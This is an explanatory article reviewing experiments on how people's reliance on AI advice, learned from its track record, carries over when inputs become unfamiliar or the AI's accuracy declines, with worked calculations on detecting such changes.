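# How reliance learned on an AI system carries over to new tasks and unfamiliar inputs

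## What people learn from an AI's record, and what can change afterwards

Reliance on AI is whether a person follows, changes or ignores an AI system's advice. It comes up wherever a system makes recommendations and a person makes the final decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default beside an application. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers first studied reliance on older kinds of automation, and have since studied it with machine learning and, more recently, chatbots.

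Someone who works with an AI for a while sees some of its answers turn out right and others wrong. This track record is often their best guide to when to follow the system. But it comes from certain cases, one version of the system, and usually one job, and any of these can change. Carry-over is the effect of that earlier experience on what the person believes and does in the new setting. It can be useful, because people don't have to start from nothing each time, but it can also lead them to follow an AI where it no longer performs well.

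### Trust, reliance and appropriate use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, strictly separates trust from reliance. Trust is the belief that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, which researchers usually measure with rating scales, while reliance is behaviour that shows up in the user's decisions. A person can have one without the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also follow a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. And a user may rate an AI highly because it tends to agree with them, so a high rating doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes.

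Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging people by these definitions because both depend on how the case turned out. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications with identical details, and the officer approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the officer relied correctly once and over-relied once, though nobody could have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy. A person should follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would, and not otherwise, which is called calibrated reliance. Unless the AI is perfect, even a perfectly calibrated person will sometimes over-rely by the outcome-based definition.

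A person who agrees with an AI might have given the same answer without it, so agreement alone doesn't show that the advice influenced them. Most experimenters therefore ask people to answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

### People do learn from a record

In the standard experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each looked at forty real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. For each date, participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or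 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave the rest no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After twenty dates, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

The main measure was the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person switched to its answer. The model's stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in this measure between people before the feedback screen, and 1.4% afterwards. The stated accuracy shaped people's prior belief (what they expected of the model before seeing results), and the feedback moved them to a posterior belief that depended more on what they had seen.

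People also followed the model more after the feedback, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues found that the explanation that best fit their data was that participants compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model on the first twenty dates, so almost everyone had seen it do better than they had. The pattern did not hold in a follow-up where the model's stated accuracy was 90% and its observed accuracy was 55%. Participants who had scored below 55% themselves did not significantly increase their use of it. Perhaps people are less willing to follow a model that falls short of its stated accuracy, even when it is still more accurate than they are, though the researchers present this part of the analysis as exploratory.

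Another of their experiments comes closer to testing carry-over. 1,042 new participants saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates right. All of them then worked through the same second set of dates with the same model predictions, which were 80% accurate. The better the record people had seen, the more often they switched to the model's answers in the second half, whether its advertised accuracy was 50% or 90%. So a record does continue to affect reliance after it stops matching the system's accuracy. But people had little chance to notice the mismatch, because they got no results for individual dates. The task also stayed the same throughout, and the experiment took place in one sitting.

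Twenty cases give limited evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time will, by chance alone, score 70% or lower in about one in five runs of twenty cases. Yin and colleagues warn that a person who sees an unlucky run at the start may dismiss a good system.

Real users seldom get feedback on a model's performance. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that without it, people's reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This is a sensible shortcut, but it means people judge the model on the cases where they least need its help.

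### Four ways the record can go out of date

The same stale record misleads in different ways depending on what has changed.

- Unfamiliar inputs. The system and the task stay the same, but some cases are of a kind the AI handles worse. The old record still holds for the familiar ones, so the right response is selective. A person can sometimes spot these cases by looking at them.
- Falling accuracy. The AI gets worse at the work it was already doing, for example because the world has moved on since its developers trained it. Here people should follow it less across the board. They may have no way of knowing this until results come in.
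- A changed system. The developer ships an update. The new version may well be better on average and still fail on cases where the old one was dependable, so a user who had learned its weak spots now has the wrong map.
- A new task. Someone who has used an assistant to fix spreadsheets asks it a legal question. The change is obvious, but it's much less obvious how far the old record is evidence of anything.

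The categories overlap in practice. A rise in the share of unfamiliar inputs will lower an AI's overall accuracy, and a user who sees only that overall figure can't tell which kind of change has happened.

In machine learning, an input is in-distribution if it resembles the data a system was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Fok and Weld mention that a camera's automatic exposure usually works but goes wrong on snowy landscapes, which is why experienced photographers override it there. Suppose a phone maker trains its exposure software on photographs of streets and parks. A new street scene is in-distribution, while a snowfield is out-of-distribution. Training adjusted the software until it did well on streets and parks but included no check of how it handled a mostly white frame, so a picture of the snowfield may come out grey.

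Now the owner moves to a ski resort for the winter. The mix of scenes in front of the lens changes, but the correct exposure for any given scene doesn't. This is covariate shift, which *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook by Sebastian Raschka, describes as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. If the owner instead came to prefer darker pictures, the correct exposure for the same scene would change, which machine learning researchers would call concept drift. Covariate shift can also happen without new kinds of input, for example if snow scenes made up only a few of the training scenes but half of the scenes in use.

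An owner who learned in town to leave the camera on automatic, and does the same on the slopes, carries that reliance over to new conditions. Cases like this are ordinary. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of debugging as a way to train users, describes data from unknown distributions as common in practice.

### What carry-over costs

Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate how large the damage is and which cases it affects. In this example, an AI is right on 85% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, while a person working alone is right on 65% of both. One case in five is unfamiliar.

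| What the person does | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 85% | 55% | 79% |
| Follows it on familiar cases, uses own judgement on unfamiliar ones | 85% | 65% | 81% |
| Never follows it | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The weighted average is 79 for the person who always follows the AI (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 55) and 81 for the one who switches (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 65). Carrying the habit of following over to the unfamiliar cases therefore lowers the total by 2 points and the score on those cases by 10. The overall loss is the share of unfamiliar cases times the gap between person and AI on them, so when those cases are rare, the total barely shows the bad habit. If the unfamiliar cases are all one type of patient, for example, those patients take the full 10-point loss.

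The person who always follows the AI also appears to do well. They score 14 points higher than they would alone, and a feedback screen like the one in the speed-dating experiment would show them this. That comparison alone gives them no reason to change what they do. They would lose their advantage over working alone only if two thirds of the cases were unfamiliar.

A count of over-reliance can be misleading, as the same numbers show. In 100 cases, the person who always follows the AI accepts 21 wrong answers. The person who switches accepts 12, all of them on familiar cases, where following was the right policy. That is nine fewer, but the person who switches also makes seven mistakes of their own on the 20 unfamiliar cases, so they make only two fewer mistakes overall.

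It also matters which cases people choose to decide for themselves. Someone who follows the AI on a random four-fifths of cases scores about 76%, which is worse than always following it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares each participant with an ideally rational person who must follow the AI equally often. Any loss the ideal person suffers comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. Any further loss by the participant comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, which the paper calls discrimination loss. A general warning to be more careful with AI might reduce people's overall reliance without helping them choose when to follow it.

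Carrying reliance over to unfamiliar cases does harm only where the AI has become less accurate than the person. If the AI had been right on 70% of the unfamiliar cases, the person who kept following it would have scored 82%, more than the person who switched.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test needs a learning phase, in which people work with the AI and find out after each decision whether it was right. Then something changes in one of the four ways above, and a test phase begins. In this phase, people give their own answer, see the AI's advice and make a final decision, without being told the results. If the feedback continued, they would start to learn the new situation, and after the first few cases the experiment would measure how quickly they relearn.

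A study of carry-over also needs a control group that goes straight to the test phase, because people arrive with expectations about AI from elsewhere. Suppose people who went through the learning phase follow the AI on 80% of the unfamiliar cases. If people who had never seen the system also follow it 80% of the time, the learning phase had no effect. The difference between the groups is the carry-over. A third group that goes through the learning phase and then sees no change would help rule out boredom and fatigue.

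Finally, the researchers should score familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. With the numbers above, telling 79% from 81% takes about 6,300 decisions per group for the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 55% from 65% on the unfamiliar cases takes about 370. (Both figures treat decisions as independent, which is generous when one person makes twenty of them.)

Many studies lack one of these parts, often because they were designed to answer a different question. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the experiments they reviewed measure reliance one interaction at a time, and that few follow how it develops over time. The speed-dating experiment with the three different records has a learning phase, a change and a common test phase, but every participant saw some record, so there is no untrained comparison group. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect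 of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, test each person on ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. But their training phase has at most six examples, and even the control group gets two.

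## The same task with unfamiliar inputs: predictions about defendants and professions

Unfamiliar inputs are the easiest of the four changes to create in an experiment. A researcher leaves one kind of case out of the AI's training data, then shows people both that kind and the kind the AI was trained on. Liu and colleagues did this for three tasks, with 3,888 participants in all. They describe their study as the first attempt to include unfamiliar inputs in experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

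In earlier studies, experimenters usually split a dataset at random, trained an AI on one part and tested people on the other. The test cases then resembled the training cases, so the AI performed at its best, and people with AI advice tended to do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The researchers suspected that people would have more to contribute on cases unlike the training data, because they might notice when the AI was applying a pattern that no longer held. They predicted that people would agree with the AI less often on such cases and would accept fewer of its wrong answers.

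### Young defendants and short biographies

Two of the tasks concern defendants in the United States. ICPSR is a Department of Justice dataset about people arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants predict whether a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release by missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. COMPAS is a smaller dataset that researchers took up after the news organisation ProPublica published an article on bias in machine predictions. Participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. In both tasks, they see seven facts about each person, including age, race and criminal history. The third dataset, BIOS, contains biographies from the web, and participants choose whether the subject is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The researchers picked these five from 29 professions because a classifier confused them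 most.

To make some cases unfamiliar, the researchers sorted each dataset by one attribute, split it into ten equal bins and left some bins out of the AI's training data. In ICPSR, familiar defendants were 25 or older and unfamiliar ones were younger. In COMPAS, the cutoff was 26. Familiar biographies had at least 281 characters, and unfamiliar ones were shorter, at most two or three sentences. The AI was a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature.

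This is close to a pure covariate shift. Leaving young people out changes the mix of defendants in the training data, but a 22-year-old with two prior arrests is exactly as likely to miss a court date as before. (The researchers also balanced the test cases so that half the defendants in each bin had broken the terms of release, which alters the odds somewhat.)

The model may have done poorly on young defendants because of how the researchers coded age. They turned each feature into a set of yes-or-no columns. If each age had its own column, the columns for ages under 25 were empty throughout training and never got a weight. A prediction about a 20-year-old would then have used only the other six features.

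An unfamiliar input doesn't always make an AI worse. When the researchers split the data by gender instead, the model's accuracy differed by only about 1 point in ICPSR and 3 in BIOS. They wanted a big drop, so they chose the splits that produced the biggest one. Then they drew the 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar test cases five times at random and kept the draw with the largest gap. The drop in this experiment is therefore probably larger than the same change of inputs would usually cause. Choosing a large drop is reasonable in a study of how people respond to one, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how much a real system's accuracy would fall.

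### Six examples

Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, divided at random into six groups of 216. Everyone went through a training phase and then judged twenty cases, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar. What separated the groups was how much they saw of the AI:

- The unassisted group saw nothing from the AI at any point. They worked through two examples to get used to the task.
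- Two training-only groups worked through six examples (five for biographies) with the AI's prediction and an explanation of it, and then judged the twenty cases alone.
- Three advised groups had the same six or five examples, and also saw the AI's prediction and an explanation beside each of the twenty cases.

After each training example, participants learned the correct answer, and everyone except the unassisted group took a short quiz on which features had pushed the prediction which way. They did not see the correct answers during the twenty test cases. In an exit survey, they guessed how many of those cases the AI had got right.

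Six examples are very little evidence of how accurate an AI is. An AI that is right 68% of the time gets about four out of six right on average, and one that is right 55% of the time gets about three. An algorithm also chose the examples to cover the features that mattered most to the model, rather than at random, so even a participant who kept count would have learned little about its accuracy. The researchers had planned ten examples, but people in an online pilot complained that the training took too long.

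The training also seems to have had little effect on performance. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the training-only groups and the unassisted group in any of the three tasks. Every group that received advice on the test cases had already seen the AI at work in training, so the experiment has no group that received advice without training, which a direct test of carry-over needs.

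### Little to lose by following

The unassisted group's scores give the accuracy of people alone, and the AI's scores on the same cases give its accuracy alone.

| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar (25 and over) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar (26 and over) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
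| COMPAS | Unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| BIOS | Familiar (281 characters or more) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| BIOS | Unfamiliar (shorter) | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

The AI did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, and on young defendants it was barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. People also did about 5 points worse on young defendants, so these cases were harder for everyone as well as unfamiliar to the AI. Short biographies were easier for people than long ones.

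The table contains hardly any cases where carried-over reliance would do harm. In ICPSR, someone who always followed the AI on young defendants would expect to do 0.9 points worse than someone who always ignored it. The follower would do slightly better in COMPAS and 8 points better on short biographies. So the experiment can show whether people change how they treat the advice, but it can't show much harm if they don't.

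The accuracy results fit this. On familiar cases, every group scored significantly below the AI in every task. On young defendants the gap closed, mostly because the AI was less accurate on them, and no group did significantly better than the AI. On short biographies, all six groups still scored significantly below it. Advice made no detectable difference to accuracy in the two defendant tasks. Each group made 2,160 judgements of each kind, enough to detect a difference of about four points, so smaller effects could have been missed.

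### Agreement fell for defendants and rose for biographies

Liu and colleagues measured agreement, the share of cases in which a participant gave the same answer as the AI. They call agreement with correct predictions "appropriate agreement" and agreement with wrong predictions "overtrust". The table shows how agreement changed from familiar to unfamiliar cases. Only statistically significant differences count as changes.

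| Task | All predictions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Fell in all six groups | Fell in five groups | Fell in all six groups |
| COMPAS | Fell in four groups | No change | Fell in three groups |
| BIOS | Rose in one group | Rose in five groups | No change in five groups |

The drop for defendants was around 10 points. The rise for biographies was under 4 points and usually under 2.

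The researchers found the defendant results encouraging. They write that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong about young defendants, and were better at telling its mistakes from its correct predictions in those cases. For familiar defendants, people agreed with the AI at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, but for unfamiliar ones, several groups agreed with it significantly more often when it was right.

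Biographies needed a different explanation, because people agreed with the AI more often where it had become less accurate. The researchers attribute this to confidence. In pilot sessions, 15 people from a university talked through their decisions aloud, and they felt more confident about professions than about defendants because a biography gave them information they could use. The researchers argue that a long biography makes people confident enough to overrule the AI even when it is right, and that people who see only a sentence or two turn to the AI because they can't settle on an answer.

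If both readings are right, people faced with unfamiliar inputs use their own judgment when they feel able to judge the case, and defer to the AI when the case seems to give them too little information. This habit would be worrying, because how sure a person feels is not necessarily connected to whether the AI's training data included similar cases.

### The people who never saw the AI's answers

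Both readings have a problem. Even people who never saw the AI's predictions matched many of them. In ICPSR, the unassisted group's agreement with the AI fell significantly from familiar to unfamiliar defendants, and so did its agreement with wrong predictions. These participants can't have recognised that the AI was making more mistakes, because they never saw its predictions. Liu and colleagues say that agreement can be interpreted as trust only in the groups that saw the predictions, but they use the word "overtrust" for all six groups.

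Agreement between a person and an AI can fall even if nobody notices a change. Suppose the person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *h*, and the AI with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), since they match when both are right and when both are wrong. With the ICPSR accuracies, this is 54% for familiar defendants (0.609 × 0.684 + 0.391 × 0.316) and 51% for unfamiliar ones (0.559 × 0.550 + 0.441 × 0.450). The drop of about three points comes entirely from both being less accurate on unfamiliar defendants.

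The real overlap was much larger, and we can estimate it roughly from the published figures. A participant is right when they match a correct prediction or differ from a wrong one. On familiar defendants, people matched right and wrong predictions at about the same rate, *g*. Then 60.9 = 68.4*g* + 31.6(1 − *g*), which makes *g* about 80%. People who had never seen the model's answers therefore gave the same answer as the model roughly four times in five.

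The participants and the model worked from the same seven facts, and both counted a long list of prior arrests or missed court dates against a defendant. They also made many of the same mistakes, so people often matched the model's wrong predictions.

This overlap could easily shrink for young defendants. Most people have some opinion about whether a 19-year-old is more likely to get into trouble than a 40-year-old, and they would have used it, but the model had no data on anyone that young. When a person and the model treat age differently, they agree less often, and agreement may fall most where the model is wrong, whether or not the person has any view of the AI.

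The pilot sessions are consistent with this. When participants disagreed with the AI, they gave reasons about the defendant. One thought a drug offence too minor to suggest that someone would break the terms of release, though the model treated it as a warning sign. Another had seen training examples in which a drug offence went with a history of missed court dates, and decided that a new defendant with the offence but no missed dates would be fine. This participant had carried over a rule about defendants from training, rather than a view of when the AI could be relied on.

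### Testing the explanation for biographies

The same check weakens the explanation for the biography results, which depends on people turning to the AI when a text is too short. Agreement with the AI's correct predictions also rose among the unassisted and training-only participants, who had no AI during the test. Without AI help, agreeing with a correct prediction means answering correctly, so the rise shows that, among the biographies the AI classified correctly, these participants did better on the short ones.

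They did better on short biographies overall, too, scoring 68.4% against 63.5%, a significant difference in the unassisted group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that short texts left people unable to decide. Perhaps short biographies tend to state the essential facts about someone's job, while longer ones add details that suggest several professions, as when a professor of surgery mentions teaching, research and patients. People might still have felt less sure about the short texts, which the experiment could have tested by asking how confident they were in each answer.

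Overall agreement rose significantly in only one of the six groups, and by less than 4 points. That was one of the advised groups, so people may defer slightly more to an AI when inputs become unfamiliar, but the evidence is weak.

Agreement rates also don't show how many mistakes people accept. On biographies, the advised groups matched wrong predictions about as often on short texts as on long ones, but the AI was wrong on 23% of the short texts and 16% of the long ones. People would therefore accept almost 50% more wrong answers when reading short biographies than when reading the same number of long ones. In ICPSR, the AI's error rate rose from 32% to 45%, so people would have had to cut their rate of agreement with wrong predictions by almost a third to accept the same number of wrong answers.

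### What the advice added

Measuring reliance means finding how much more often people gave the AI's answer because they saw it. Here, that is an advised group's rate of agreement with the AI minus the unassisted group's, calculated separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

Comparing advised people with unassisted people can reverse the conclusion suggested by the raw agreement rates. In an invented example, unassisted people match 80% of the AI's wrong predictions on familiar cases and 66% on unfamiliar ones, while advised people match 85% and 75%. The advice added 5 points of agreement on familiar cases and 9 on unfamiliar ones, so it influenced people more where it was less accurate, even though the 10-point drop in advised people's agreement looks like caution.

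Liu and colleagues did compare people who saw the AI's predictions with people who did not, within each kind of case. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, those who saw the predictions generally matched more of the wrong ones. In ICPSR, for example, all three advised groups did so significantly more often than the unassisted group. This is good evidence of over-reliance on unfamiliar inputs, because the groups differed in whether they received advice during the test. The advice had little effect on total scores for defendants, presumably because the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised, so it changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

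The analysis doesn't test whether the advice increased agreement more, less or equally on unfamiliar cases compared with familiar ones. The closest evidence comes from COMPAS, where overall agreement fell significantly for young defendants in all three groups that judged the test cases alone, but in only one of the three advised groups. One possible explanation is that people who saw the AI's answers followed them about as readily for young defendants as for older ones, which would have hidden some of the drop that occurs without advice. But this is only a hint, because one result being significant and another not doesn't prove that the two differ.

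Participants in this experiment answered each case only once, and those in the advised groups saw the AI's prediction before answering. Asking them to answer alone first, as most experimenters do, would have helped more than usual here, because the rate of accidental agreement with the AI changed with the inputs.

Accidental agreement could also affect people's opinion of an AI. Participants did not see results during the test, and Lu and Yin found that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. Someone who feels sure about several young defendants and sees the AI contradict them might start to doubt it. They would then rely on it less without having noticed anything about age, perhaps even for older defendants, where its predictions were still better than theirs. Each participant's twenty cases included both kinds of defendant, so this experiment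 can't cleanly detect such a spillover. A version in which some people saw only familiar cases, and others switched to unfamiliar ones halfway through, could be used to test for it.

### A tool that might have exposed the problem

The explanations came in two forms. The static one coloured each feature to show which way it pushed the prediction. The interactive one also let some participants edit a copy of the defendant's profile and watch the prediction change, so they could move the age slider from 40 to 20 to see how the AI handled age. For biographies, they could delete words.

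Interactive explanations did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions on either kind of case. In the ICPSR task, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often. Participants who used the interactive version were also more likely to name age among the three features that had most influenced their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which predicts the outcome better. Age was the one feature that marked the unfamiliar cases, but paying more attention to it didn't help them find the AI's mistakes. In both defendant tasks they also rated the AI's assistance as more useful than people with static explanations did, although their accuracy was the same.

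Part of the reason may be that people stop checking. In the pilot sessions, some participants used the interactive tool only when prompted. One used it on the first few examples to learn the AI's decision boundaries, then stopped using it: "Once I get it in training, I don't need them when I predict." This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the later cases resemble the early ones.

The two kinds of case were separated by age, which was on the screen for every defendant and divided the groups cleanly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be gradual and hard to measure. Their participants were also crowdworkers, and a judge who has dealt with hundreds of young defendants might notice odd predictions about them that a layperson would miss. We can't predict how either a less clear difference or more expert participants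 would change the results. A judge would also have firmer opinions, and might disagree with the AI more on both kinds of case.

### When people know that the inputs have changed

The instructions printed in the paper don't mention that the AI's training data left out young defendants or short biographies, so anyone who adjusted to the shift had to work it out from the cases. Users of a real system may know more. For example, a hospital might tell its doctors that a tool was trained only on adults. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examines reliance when people are aware of covariate shift, and their *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022) studies teaching people about machine learning.

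Whether people should keep following an AI that has become less accurate depends on whether it is still more accurate than they are. Suppose participants are correctly warned that the AI is less accurate on short biographies, and they respond by deciding those cases alone. Based on the accuracies in the table, they would score 68.4%, compared with 76.6% if they followed the AI. If they responded the same way to a true warning about young defendants in ICPSR, they would score 0.9 points higher than by following the AI.

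## AI advice that becomes less accurate during use

An AI can also become less accurate at a task it has always done. This is harder to notice than an unfamiliar input, because individual cases look the same as before. In the defendant experiments, anyone could see that a person was 19. When a radiologist's software starts missing more tumours, the mammograms and the software's markings still look ordinary, and the only sign is that the software is wrong more often. How soon a person could notice depends on how far the accuracy falls and on whether they ever find out the correct answers.

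### How many results it takes

Suppose an AI's accuracy was 90% and may have dropped to 60%, and someone checks each answer against the truth. An error is four times as likely if accuracy has dropped (40% against 10%), so each error multiplies the odds of a drop by 4. A correct answer is 1.5 times as likely if accuracy hasn't dropped (90% against 60%), so each one divides the odds by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a running total that rises by ln 4 (1.39) with each error and falls by ln 1.5 (0.41) with each correct answer.

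A person who starts at even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 before acting needs the tally to reach ln 20, or 3.00. Three errors in the first five cases are enough, since they bring the odds to 28 to 1, but three errors in the first six bring them to only 19 to 1. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the tally rises by an average of 0.31 per case (0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41), so the person needs about 10 cases.

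Smaller drops take far longer, because errors become weaker evidence and also turn up less often.

| Drop in accuracy | Each error adds | Each success subtracts | Average gain per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 90% to 75% | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.092 | 32 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.044 | 67 |

The true averages are slightly higher, since the last error usually takes the tally past the threshold. The threshold isn't especially strict, because up to one careful observer in twenty will reach it at some point and raise a false alarm even if the AI hasn't changed.

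This calculation assumes that the observer knows both accuracy rates, knows when the drop would have started, and sees every outcome. Real users rarely have this information.

People can miss a drop in an AI's accuracy just because they don't know the new rate. If someone is watching for a fall to 60% and accuracy has actually fallen to 80%, their tally of evidence for a drop goes down by 0.05 per case on average, so they would usually become more confident that accuracy had not changed.

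Not knowing when the decline began is just as damaging. After 100 cases with the AI at its old level, the tally is about −23. Someone who keeps counting from there will need around 80 bad cases, rather than 10, to reach 20 to 1. Quality-control engineers avoid this by resetting the tally to zero whenever it goes negative, though this causes more false alarms over a long period. A person relying on a general impression of the AI built up over months has no such reset.

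Lu and Yin point out that some outcomes become known only much later, as with long-term investments, and others never do. A college can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done. If it follows an AI's recommendations to reject, it will never see the AI's mistakes among those applicants, however common they become.

### Judging the AI by agreement

Lu and Yin found that people who aren't told the outcomes judge a model by how often it agrees with them. In their experiment, 301 people predicted the results of thirty speed dates. The first phase used twenty dates that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. The researchers built three models that were each right on 70% of these dates but agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Everyone then saw the same ten harder dates with the same model predictions.

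In the second phase, participants who had worked with the most agreeable model switched to its answers significantly more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, and more of their final answers matched its wrong predictions.

In this experiment, people's opinion of the AI changed while its accuracy stayed the same. The experiment didn't include a drop in accuracy, but it should also be possible for accuracy to fall while people's opinion stays the same. If an AI gets worse mainly by making the mistakes its users would make, it will agree with them as often as before, and they will have no reason to doubt it.

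Agreement with an AI is a poor gauge of its accuracy, even when its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Someone who is right two thirds of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 63% of yes-or-no cases and with a 60% accurate AI on 53%. From agreement alone, they need about 140 cases to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the AI's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%, compared with about 10 if they see outcomes. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement falls from 82% to 58%, and they need about 19 cases. So people who are good at the task can nearly do without outcomes, but those who need the AI most are the least able to tell from agreement that it has got worse.

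In Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 people, a screen after the first twenty dates gave the model's accuracy as either 50% or 80%. This figure strongly affected how much people relied on the model afterwards, and how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer had a detectable effect. Showing the figure is helpful if it is current, but a figure from before a drop in accuracy may well keep people from realizing that the AI has become less accurate when they start to disagree with it more often.

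In a third experiment, confident disagreement with the model lowered reliance on it only among people who had also felt sure about the dates on which they and the model agreed. It made no significant difference among people who had agreed with the model mostly on dates they found hard.

### People who stop looking

People sometimes miss visible failures because their attention is elsewhere. Aviation researchers call this complacency, meaning that a crew assumes without good reason that a system is working and stops watching it.

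*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. A report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks while software monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

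For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, though the researchers also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

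The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose software alternated in reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed than people whose software had constant reliability. After the fourth block, the alternating group caught more than 80%, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The alternating group did no worse at the other two tasks, so they hadn't simply moved effort from those tasks to monitoring.

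Among people whose software stayed equally reliable throughout, the level of reliability made no significant difference to how watchful they were. Those with the 56% software faced seven misses every ten minutes, but did not become noticeably more watchful than those who faced two. The researchers explain this with psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two reliability levels.

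The closest thing to a decline came in the last twenty minutes, when the researchers shut off the gauge software. An observer who noticed every malfunction would have needed only two to four of them, less than three minutes' worth, to reach odds of 20 to 1. People who had worked with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than those who had worked with alternating reliability. Lack of practice can't easily explain this, because in the ten blocks before the shutdown, software with a constant 56% reliability had left its users 70 malfunctions to catch, while the alternating software had left only 45.

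People who had experienced repeated drops in reliability coped better with a total failure, which is the idea behind deliberately exposing people to failures in training. But the experiment had no group that always watched the gauges unaided, so we can't tell from it whether constant reliability made people worse than they would have been without any software. In a separate experiment in the same report, people had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes and then took it back, four times. They did no worse afterwards than before, so a short spell of automation doesn't seem to damage the ability to do the task.

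In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people's only task was to watch the gauges. They caught the software's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability varied. So Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only in people who had other tasks to do, and most people who work with an AI use it because they have other tasks to do.

### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

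Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but no real AI was involved. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten served to establish the system's credibility.

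The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

| Experience | Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct answers in a row are decent evidence that an AI is accurate. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the remaining 40, has about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. For one that is right 90% of the time, the chance is about a third. The readers therefore had good reason to think the system was accurate before it got worse without any announcement.

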